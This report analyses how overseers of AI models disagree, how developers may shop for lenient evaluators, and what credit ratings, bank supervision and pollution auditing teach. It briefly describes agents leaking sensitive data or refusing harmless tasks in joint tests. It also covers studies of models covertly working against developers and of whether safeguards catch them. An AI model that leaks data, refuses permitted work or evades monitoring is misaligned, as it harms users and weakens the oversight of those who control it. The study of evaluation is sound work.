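According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), covers nine languages in detail, from Cantonese to Telugu. Participants asked organisers to keep an AI judge's verdicts out of the human reviewers' main worksheets so that the verdicts would not influence the reviewers.

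The organisers made that change in the third exercise, in 2025, which tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one of the exercise's two strands, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran the main tests and sent the results to the other institutes to assess. Reviewers might disagree about whether an agent had caused harm even when they had the same record of what it had done. Some reviewers also forced every case into pass or fail, while others more readily marked cases as impossible to assess.

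AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Sometimes an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. The humans failed it for partly complying, but some AI judges passed it because it had not finished. The AI judges were usually more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese.

The other strand covered hacking. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two openly available models on two sets of hacking challenges, then changed one setting at a time. The choice of challenge set affected the success rate most. Changing the prompt or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text one model could use barely helped it on the harder set. The effect of extra effort can therefore vary greatly between tests. Two teams measuring hacking skill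 might get different results mainly because they picked different challenges.

Chance also affected the results. On the easier set, one model solved 45 of the 79 challenges on only some of its ten attempts, and the other model did so for 39. Two teams that each made a single attempt could easily have disagreed about many of those challenges. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

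The fraud and leak tests ran each of 156 tasks once per model and language. The stronger model passed about 46% of them on average. If two teams each drew a different set of 156 tasks from the same large pool, their scores could easily differ by up to 11 percentage points because of sampling alone.

These exercises were less independent than the number of participants suggests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined all three published exercises and found that the institutes that led each one also ran the models. It found no record that Kenya, which wrote tasks for the third exercise, ran a model. The US took part in the pilot but not in the third exercise.

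A 2026 test by institutes in Singapore and South Korea came closer to comparing independent teams. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the two institutes gave three unnamed models the same office tasks and scored them with the same AI judge and criteria, but each built its own test software. For instance, Singapore used local or imitation tools, while Korea connected some tasks to live services. Each team ran every task ten times per model. The results for the six tasks that Singapore designed were as follows.

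| Model | Fully correct runs, Singapore | Fully correct runs, Korea | Fully safe runs, Singapore | Fully safe runs, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.3% | 41.7% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 100% | 98.3% |
| C | 50.0% | 43.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% |

Both teams found that Model B handled sensitive data most safely, by a wide margin. But it completed the most tasks correctly in Singapore's tests and the fewest in Korea's. If all the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. However, the runs weren't fully independent, because they repeated the same six tasks, and this was the largest of several gaps. The teams' figures for the share of runs that were both correct and safe were within five percentage points of each other for the other two models, and for all three models on Korea's six tasks.

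Baek and colleagues also suggest a way to reduce disagreement. They broke each task into narrow, factual questions, such as whether an agent had disclosed an API key in an email. Human reviewers agreed with the AI judge on 99.3% of the questions they checked in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. These rates are not directly comparable with those from the third exercise, which measured agreement on whole tasks, but reviewers and the judge still agreed on 91.7% of whole runs in Singapore's sample.

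Some disagreements remained. In one task, an agent had to summarise a list of software problems without revealing secrets, but it read only the titles. The AI judge called this safe because no secrets leaked. A human reviewer said the run had not tested the agent's ability to protect secrets. An overseer who counts such cases as passes will give the model a higher safety rating than one who excludes them.

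### Ratings of companies and examinations of banks

Other fields have measured disagreement between evaluators for longer. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies that rate companies on their environmental, social and governance conduct. Investors use these ratings to choose shares. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that the ratings moved perfectly together.

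The researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into a common set of categories, which let them separate three causes of the divergence. Agencies differ in scope if one considers lobbying and another ignores it. They differ in measurement if one judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. They differ in weight if a category counts for more in one agency's final rating than in another's. Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

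If AI evaluation follows the same pattern, agreeing on how much weight to give each risk would achieve little by itself, and agreeing on what to record would help more. Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced its marks in individual categories. An AI overseer who already trusts or distrusts a developer could make the same mistake.

Two nonprofits rated AI companies in July 2025. The *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with catastrophic risks, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and both xAI and Meta a D. SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they disagreed on whether Meta was ahead of Google DeepMind. A likely reason is that SaferAI rated only risk management, while the index covered a wider range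 of conduct. Five companies are too few to measure agreement reliably.

Bank supervision provides a better test of whether overseers differ in strictness when the rules are the same. Many American banks with state charters have two supervisors, one state and one federal, who take turns examining them at intervals set by law. Both rate a bank's soundness on a five-point scale. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare the two supervisors' ratings of the same bank. Because the bank could not choose whose turn it was, the comparison largely rules out weaker banks having picked gentler examiners.

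In one study, federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed the downgrades by upgrading more often. The study linked the gap to state examiners giving more weight to local economic conditions and, to some extent, to differences in resources. It found no support for the theory that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Leniency also appears to have done harm, since states with more lenient examiners had higher rates of bank failure.

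AI overseers may therefore continue to differ in strictness even when they follow the same rulebook. Rotating overseers among developers at least makes those differences measurable. If each developer has only one overseer, nobody can tell whether a high pass rate reflects safe models or a lenient overseer.

### Turning several verdicts into one decision

When verdicts conflict, the outcome depends on the rule for combining them. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways for an organisation to choose projects. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, while in a polyarchy any one decision-maker can approve it. A polyarchy accepts more projects than a hierarchy, both good and bad. Which one performs better depends on how common bad projects are, how much harm they do and how well the decision-makers can recognise them.

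If any overseer can block an AI model, the system works like a hierarchy, even if no overseer outranks the others. If a developer can release a model once any one overseer approves it, the system works like a polyarchy.

Suppose five independent overseers examine a model for the same risk. Each wrongly fails 5% of sound models and misses 30% of serious flaws. If any one of them can block a model, they will block a sound one about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The table compares this veto with other rules.

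| A model is blocked if | Sound models wrongly blocked | Flawed models wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one overseer objects | 22.6% | 0.2% |
| At least two object | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| A majority of three or more objects | 0.1% | 16.3% |
| All five object | Almost none | 83.2% |

Majority rule almost eliminates false alarms, but it passes about one flawed model in six. Requiring two objections is a useful compromise because it removes nine-tenths of the veto's false alarms and still catches about 97% of flawed models.

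The best rule depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If one model in 20 has a serious flaw, majority rule leads to the least expected harm only when a miss is less than about three times as bad as a false alarm. Above that, requiring two objections is best until a miss is about 136 times as bad, and the veto is best beyond that. A few weeks' delay might cost a developer a great deal, but an engineered pandemic would be far more than 136 times as bad. For less serious harms, a lone objection is a weaker reason to stop a release.

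These calculations assume that the overseers' mistakes are independent. The more their mistakes overlap, the less the choice of rule matters.

Voting also makes little sense when overseers cover different risks. If one examines biology and four examine other subjects, the four have no evidence about the biological risks. Under majority rule, their votes would still release a model that the only overseer qualified to judge those risks considered dangerous.

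One solution is to let any overseer object but require a second examination of the objection before it blocks the release. In the five-overseer example, suppose each objection leads to a new test with the same error rates, and blocks the release only if the model fails that test too. The overseers would then wrongly block about 1.2% of sound models and pass about 3.5% of flawed ones. A different specialist should design and run the retest.

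In the US, there is usually no such rule for a new frontier model. The developer reads whatever reports it has commissioned or allowed and decides for itself.

### Conflicting demands and public confusion

Disagreement between overseers is easier for a developer to handle when one is simply stricter than the other. If one requires a model to refuse 95% of dangerous requests and another requires 99%, the developer knows that meeting the higher standard will satisfy both, though it costs more.

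Different overseers can make incompatible demands. Reviewers in the network's third exercise had to decide whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. One overseer could treat this as a leak, while another could fail an agent for refusing a legitimate task, as the exercise did when agents refused harmless tasks outright. The agent would then fail one of the two tests whether it sent the data or refused. Asking the user what to do might satisfy both overseers, but the developer would have to know about both standards in advance.

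More overseers make such conflicts more likely. The remedy is for overseers to agree on the requirement, though each can still choose how to test for it.

Most people cannot check an evaluator's code, so they have to decide whom to believe. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) showed Americans profiles of fictional scientists with impressive credentials and varied the position each scientist took on issues such as climate change. Participants were much more likely to regard a scientist as a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert when that position fitted their own cultural outlook. People who already favour or fear AI might choose between conflicting evaluators in the same way.

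Professionals may respond to conflicting estimates with caution. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011), Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues asked American insurers to price hypothetical risks. In some cases, experts agreed on a range of probabilities. In others, each group of experts gave a precise figure, but the figures conflicted. For floods and hurricanes, the insurers tended to charge more when the experts conflicted than when they agreed on a range, but for house fires they tended to charge less.

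The experiments suggest that how experts present a disagreement matters. Two evaluators who jointly report a range and explain it may cause less confusion than two who separately publish precise, incompatible numbers. However, neither experiment involved AI evaluators, and neither establishes that people will dismiss all verdicts when they conflict.

### Keeping the disagreement on record

Publishing only one verdict would be the wrong way to solve these problems. In the 2024 pilot, the institutes looked into the gap between their maths scores and found differences in their software that a single institute might never have noticed. If all three had used Singapore's original settings, they would probably have agreed on a score about six points too low. A single published figure for Sol's time horizon would likewise have hidden how much the estimate depended on how cheating was treated.

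Disagreement between overseers is most useful when someone finds out what caused it. The overseers could do this in a reconciliation report, a joint document explaining why their verdicts differ. They would first record their methods and thresholds, and each would reach a verdict before seeing the others'. Then they would exchange transcripts and score one another's results. If two overseers score the same transcript differently, the cause is how they judge it. If they score it alike but their own tests produced different behaviour, the cause is more likely to be the tasks, the harness, the effort or chance. Changing one of these at a time would narrow down the cause further.

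The report should include the original verdicts as well as any revised ones, as Singapore did in the pilot by publishing both 89.9% and 96.2%. If only the revised verdicts are published, overseers may feel pressure to converge, and readers can't tell a corrected error from a compromise. Publishing both lets overseers share evidence and still judge it separately.

The main objection to reconciliation is that it takes time. The pilot, which used an open model and public tests, took parts of two months, with weekly meetings. Overseers may have only a few days before a release, so they could limit the work to disagreements that would change the decision and explain the rest later. For example, a two-point difference matters little if both scores are far from the threshold.

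Some disagreements will remain even with better testing because they concern values, such as how much risk people should accept. Two overseers can agree on how often a model helps with a dangerous request and still set different thresholds for what is acceptable. More tests will not resolve that difference, so whoever has authority over the release has to choose a threshold and defend it in public.

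## How a developer can choose a lenient overseer

A developer that expects a strict verdict can look for a more lenient one without changing its model. It can hire a different evaluator, arrange its business so that a different regulator is in charge, or commission several assessments and publish only the one it likes.

A developer may have good reasons to change evaluators. It may want a team that works faster or knows more about biology, or it may have repaired a model that failed one test and want a second team to check the repair. The change is forum shopping when the developer takes the same model to a new evaluator and does not disclose the first one's unfavorable verdict.

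### How selection inflates verdicts

Selection can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose that each evaluator's score equals the model's true score plus a random error, and that the errors average zero, follow a bell curve and are independent of one another. A single score is then as likely to be too low as too high, but the best of several will usually be too high. On average, the best of two scores lies 0.56 standard deviations above the truth, the best of three 0.85 and the best of five 1.16. (The standard deviation measures the typical size of an error.)

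Suppose a model's true safety score is 70, the pass mark is 75 and the standard deviation of evaluators' scores is 5 points. One evaluator would pass the model about 16% of the time. A developer that asks three evaluators and publishes the best score will report 74.2 on average and get a pass about 40% of the time. With five evaluators, the average rises to 75.8 and the chance of a pass to 58%.

The same thing happens with pass-or-fail verdicts. If each of n independent evaluators wrongly passes a flawed model with probability p, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that all of them do is pⁿ. With p at 20%, the results are as follows.

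| Evaluators | At least one passes the flawed model | All pass the flawed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% |

Independence between overseers therefore protects the public when a model must satisfy all of them, but does harm when one pass is enough, because differing verdicts give the developer more to choose from. Five evaluators who always agreed would give the flawed model a 20% chance of passing under either rule. If evaluators' scoring errors are partly correlated, the inflation in the best score is multiplied by √(1 − r), where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the best of three scores is about 0.60 standard deviations too high, compared with 0.85 when the errors are independent.

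A change to a bond index shows how the rule for combining verdicts affects the strictness of a check. Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and until July 2005 Lehman's index classified each corporate bond by the lower of its ratings from two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). As Becker and Milbourn (2011) describe in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, the index then added a third agency, Fitch, and used the middle rating. Suppose each agency independently has a 20% chance of rating a risky bond as safe. The old rule would accept 4% of risky bonds and the new one 10.4%, since any two favourable ratings would be enough. The new rule would therefore be a weaker check against risky bonds, though it would also reject fewer sound ones.

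Readers can correct for selection if they know how many assessments a developer commissioned, but not if the failures stay confidential. Selective publication of GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was easy to spot because ARC Prize published the lower result as well as the one OpenAI announced.

A developer can also avoid a bad verdict by withholding evidence. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research points out that if an overseer fills gaps in the evidence with its best guess, a developer doing worse than that guess has a reason to stay quiet. If the overseer marks the developer down for silence instead, the company can dismiss the rating as uninformed. For example, AI Lab Watch, a website that rated developers, initially gave Google a poor security score because the company disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff said this made the ratings less credible to them.

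### What payment adds

The best-developed theory of this problem concerns credit ratings, which borrowers usually pay for. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, modelled borrowers who see several ratings and disclose only the most favourable. The agencies in the model are unbiased. They largely agree about simple assets, so the borrower gains little by shopping around, but their ratings of complex assets vary more, and the published ones become too generous.

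In the arithmetic above, complexity increases the standard deviation. If the standard deviation rises from 1 point to 10, the best of three scores overstates the truth by an average of 8.5 points instead of 0.85. Frontier models are hard to assess and their scores can vary widely with the method, so a developer could gain a lot by shopping around for an evaluator.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models rating agencies that may inflate their ratings to win business. An agency is paid only if the borrower buys its rating. The main restraint is the agency's reputation, which suffers when a borrower it rated highly fails to repay. Agencies have more reason to inflate ratings in a boom, when defaults are less likely, and when many investors take ratings at face value. Two agencies can then produce a worse result than one, because a borrower who dislikes one agency's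 rating can go to the other.

Becker and Milbourn describe how competition could weaken the restraint that the prospect of losing future profit places on an overseer. Let F be what an overseer earns by inflating one verdict, q the chance that someone exposes it, and R the future profit the overseer would lose if exposed. Inflating the verdict is profitable if F is greater than q × R. If F is $1 million, q is 10% and R is $20 million, the expected loss is $2 million, so the overseer does better by being honest. If new rivals reduce R to $5 million, the expected loss falls to $500,000 and inflating the verdict becomes profitable.

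Errors in credit ratings are slow to show because defaults are infrequent and may be years away. The same is true of verdicts about catastrophic AI risks. A mistaken verdict that a model will stay within its permitted scope is easier to expose. The hacking incidents of 2026, for example, did not take years to come to light.

### A randomised trial of environmental auditors

The strongest evidence on client-paid auditing comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire private auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The system had formal safeguards. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same plant for only three years in a row and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

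Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a four-part reform:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
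- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

The remaining plants hired their own auditors as before. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit usually cost. Some auditors apparently reported measurements they had not taken.

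In this group, 29% of audit readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract attention than very low ones. Under the reform, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked for both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest firms. Plants under the reform also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

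The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. An assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody checked its readings. With checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to become known for leniency, because plants could decide whom to rehire. And an assigned auditor whose fee was too low could not afford to do the job. Evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy improved results further.

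Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply in other sectors. In AI, repeat tests are harder to compare. A second laboratory can return to the same chimney or drain within a couple of weeks and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment, but two honest teams testing the same AI model can get very different scores, as the international exercises showed. A useful check on an AI evaluator would therefore have to hold the tasks, software and scoring fixed, or examine the evaluator's own transcripts.

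### Garages that compete to pass cars

Vehicle testing in New York offers a much larger sample. The state licenses private garages to test exhaust emissions and fixes the price, so a garage can attract drivers by passing their cars but not by charging less. A loyal customer may bring in thousands of dollars a year in repairs and servicing.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities. About 93% of tests ended in a pass. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, equivalent to passing one extra car out of every 100 that should fail. The effect of one rival was small, but the pass rate kept rising with each additional rival up to the fifth or sixth.

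Garages did not set up near one another at random, so Bennett and colleagues checked other explanations, such as city cars being cleaner or neighbouring mechanics learning from one another. But nearby rivals had no such effect on facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, as a police garage might. The effect also depended on how easily a mechanic could cheat. Federal guidelines let cars from model years 1996 to 2000 take the test with one more monitoring system not ready than newer cars were allowed, which made their results easier to manipulate. Each additional rival raised the pass rate of these older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

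New garages, which had few customers and often closed within two years, responded to a nearby rival about four times as strongly as established ones did. A new AI verifier that needs its first clients could face similar pressure, which is a reason to watch newcomers closely even if they bring new methods.

Stricter standards alone do not solve the problem. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied a state that tightened its vehicle emissions limits. Immediately after the change, more than half of the vehicles that the new limits should have put at risk of failing still passed.

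In 2012, undercover reporters from the BMJ and The Daily Telegraph posed as the makers of a hip implant that they had given dangerous design flaws, and found a European certifier prepared to approve it. The investigation showed that a manufacturer could find a lenient certifier, but it did not measure how many were lenient. Researchers could similarly test AI evaluators by giving them a model with a planted flaw among ordinary ones. They would need to keep the flawed model secure, and evaluators might guess which one it was.

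### Rating agencies that compete

The credit-rating evidence is less consistent. Moody's and S&P dominated credit rating for most of its history. Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry then rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, Becker and Milbourn could compare how Moody's and S&P behaved under different amounts of competition.

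Where Fitch gained more market share, the older agencies' ratings rose and became less informative about bond prices. They also predicted defaults less well. In one comparison of two S&P rating classes, companies in the riskier class were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those in the safer class when Fitch's share was low, but 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Borrowers who dropped the strictest agency probably do not explain this pattern, since Moody's and S&P rated almost every bond that Fitch rated. Moody's and S&P also tended to give lower ratings to the bonds that Fitch rated, whereas those ratings would tend to be higher if selection explained the industry-wide figures. Becker and Milbourn's results fit better with a change in the two older agencies' standards.

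Bae, Kang and Wang disputed even that in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015). They found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings once they had allowed for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had also tried to rule out such differences, partly by using Fitch's 1995 share of each industry's ratings to predict its later growth there. The disagreement is about whether those adjustments were good enough. The Gujarat trial should count for more than the contested evidence on Fitch, because plants were assigned to the reform at random.

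*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. DBRS itself appeared relatively lenient. Stronger regulatory pressure made agencies less likely to inflate ratings to win business.

Competition can also make ratings stricter. *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) examines the ratings of insurance companies. A.M. Best was the only agency rating insurers until S&P entered the market and required higher standards for a comparable grade. Insurers that were better than average for their A.M. Best grade tended to seek a second rating from S&P, because a stricter overseer could distinguish them from weaker insurers with the same grade.

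A careful AI developer might have the same motive. But choosing a strict evaluator only helps the developer if its customers know which evaluators are strict and care enough to reward developers that use them. Insurance customers lose money if their insurer fails, but many of the people a dangerous AI model could harm are not its developer's customers.

### Banks that choose their supervisor

American banks can choose their regulator by choosing a charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency, supervises banks with national charters. State-chartered banks answer to their state and to either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners are often tougher than state examiners on the same bank, so the choice could affect a bank's rating.

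Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, found that banks received more favourable ratings after they changed charters. The effect was large for moves in both directions, so it was not limited to banks leaving a strict federal regulator for a lenient state one. A bank may switch because its business is changing, which could also affect its rating. To account for this, Rezende used the fees that regulators charge, which can prompt a bank to move for reasons unrelated to its health.

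Banks that switched also failed more often than others with the same ratings, which suggests that their new supervisors had rated them too generously. This pattern fits Rezende's explanation that regulators compete for banks by treating newcomers better than similar banks they already supervise.

A bank can also have better reasons than leniency to switch regulators. According to the law professor Arthur Wilmarth, small community banks have switched to state charters for closer and more tailored supervision. The Richmond Fed quotes him as saying that a state regulator is more likely to answer a small bank's calls. Rosen (2005) examined whether banks benefit from switching and how their moves affect social welfare. Switching can bring benefits and still carry a risk of leniency, because a regulator that knows local banks well may also want to keep them.

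US law now restricts the most worrying bank charter changes without banning them all. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks* (2012) explains how regulators apply the relevant section of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main financial reform after the 2008 crisis. An AI law could similarly prevent a developer with a serious unresolved finding from changing evaluators until it has dealt with the finding.

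### Who picks the verifier under American AI laws

Several American schemes would let AI developers choose and pay the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that assess them. The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* identifies this as a flaw in California's SB 813, Connecticut's pilot and the federal FRONTIER Act. The schemes differ in what a developer would gain from a favourable verdict.

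If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its model, a voluntary audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, according to Mondaq. Courts may therefore count an audit in the developer's favour.

California bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work or accepting an audit if a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The ordinary audit fee presumably doesn't count as such an interest, because otherwise nobody could sell an audit. Auditors must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so an unfavourable audit would leave a record even if the developer never mentioned it. Designated IVOs must also report annually on funding sources that bear on their independence.

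Connecticut's law sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Their certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it from liability. If a developer could keep trying until one of the five certified its model, a flawed model would be much more likely to pass than with a single attempt. By requiring developers to disclose every assessment they begin, the state can limit such shopping without reducing the number of IVOs.

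The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs. The IVOs would audit the developers' risk management and send their findings to federal overseers, which would make an unfavourable finding hard to hide. But a developer could still choose an IVO with a reputation for leniency at the outset.

Auditors may also choose lenient certifiers for themselves. Several industry bodies train and certify people to audit AI. In *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (2024), Faveri, Auld and Renckens warned that these bodies could compete by making their courses cheaper and faster at the expense of quality. They recommended that governments set minimum requirements for auditors' training and credentials.

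### The dispute over licensed private verifiers

Supporters of IVOs want governments to trust private overseers only under certain conditions. Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that a government licenses and holds to its safety standards. She and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a version in 2023. The nonprofit Fathom, led by Andrew Freedman, has promoted a voluntary version in which developers gain some protection from lawsuits.

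The main argument for these proposals is that government staff know less about frontier models than the companies that build them, and that rules written in advance can quickly become outdated. The government would set the safety outcomes, and private verifiers would work out how to test for them. Verifiers would compete to develop better methods, and one that failed to secure the required outcomes could lose its licence.

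Critics doubt that developers would choose verifiers for the quality of their testing. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects IVOs to enforce the minimum the government demands and compete on speed and cost. He compares them with the agencies that gave top ratings to packages of risky mortgages before the 2008 crisis. The banks that assembled the packages paid for the ratings and could switch to a more compliant agency if one objected. The agencies had government approval, but they would have lost business immediately if they refused the work, while any penalty was about a decade away and too small to threaten their survival.

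Scholl also doubts that concern for their reputations will keep verifiers rigorous. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, lost its clients after Enron's fraud. But he argues that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. The accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000. He adds that some AI buyers might even prefer a developer with a minimal verifier, taking it as a sign that the company focuses on useful features.

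Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, a private regulator could impose meaningful penalties and still keep the client. Scholl says that Fathom's proposal doesn't give IVOs this power, so an IVO's strongest sanction would be to withdraw certification, which would also cut off its own income.

Evidence from other industries supports the critics on one important point, that a licence is not enough. Gujarat certified its auditors and New York licensed its garages, yet both had widespread false passes. Gujarat's regulator could in theory strike off dishonest auditors, but it considered their reports useless and barely reviewed them. An AI regulator would need to repeat some of the verifiers' work to know which verifiers to remove.

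Scholl goes too far, however, in suggesting that random assignment of verifiers would destroy the incentives to improve. In the second year of the Gujarat trial, auditors could not choose their clients but could still earn more by being accurate. Rewarding accuracy is not the same as rewarding the invention of new tests, but a regulator could pay for both. (AI Frontiers prefers another remedy, compulsory liability insurance, which would put insurers' own money at stake.)

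This argument is about what verifiers and developers will probably do. Scholl draws his examples from accounting and credit ratings, and does not name an AI developer that has replaced a strict evaluator with a more lenient one. Developers' incentives and the record of other industries are good enough reasons to design the schemes differently, but they do not establish that developers are already choosing evaluators for their leniency.

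### Evaluators who want to be invited back

Evaluators who refuse fees can still depend on the companies they assess, because companies mostly grant access voluntarily. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She asked what they might be leaving unsaid as a result.

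This pressure would affect what evaluators report even if no developer ever replaced one. It could lead them to choose gentler wording, narrower questions or less sensitive subjects. Outsiders would struggle to detect these choices, because evaluators seldom explain in their reports what they decided not to investigate.

Some organisations depend on access less than others. Shlegeris says that losing official relationships with AI developers would be unwelcome for Redwood Research but would not threaten its existence. An evaluator with its own research programme and several sources of income can more easily risk annoying a developer than one that exists mainly to test unreleased models. Pooling developers' payments would make evaluators less dependent on any one developer's fees, but they would also need some guarantee of continued access.

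### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. This became a public issue on 8 October 2026, when Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, began to post their accounts. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Balesni said he had worked on the company's investigation too.

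Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor how AI agents reason. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property. He denied ever sharing it, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

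OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account. They said an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the company had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. The statement, reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, did not say what the three had done. OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private.

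The public statements do not settle which of these conflicting accounts is right. A company has good reason to stop employees from sharing secrets without permission, especially when outside teams have unusually deep access. It could also use a vague confidentiality rule to punish someone who helped an evaluator find embarrassing facts. The researchers said that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Their letter to OpenAI's leaders asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Whichever account is right, clear rules would help employees cooperate with evaluators without guessing where the limits were.

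The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. A developer looking only for lenient overseers would be unlikely to choose METR, whose earlier investigation revealed the scale of the Hugging Face attack.

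OpenAI still has considerable influence over what these teams can discover. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that each team's access depends on the needs of its assessment. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

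A developer can choose strict evaluators and still limit the evidence they can use to reach their verdicts. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees. OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the access fell short of Altman's pledge.

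### Why moving elsewhere helps less

Changing jurisdiction is harder for an AI developer than changing charter is for a bank. A bank can switch to a different supervisor while keeping its branches and customers. But many technology laws apply based on where a company offers its product. The EU AI Act, for example, covers a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market even if it is based in California or Singapore. The company would still be covered if it moved its headquarters, and it would lose European customers if it withdrew the model.

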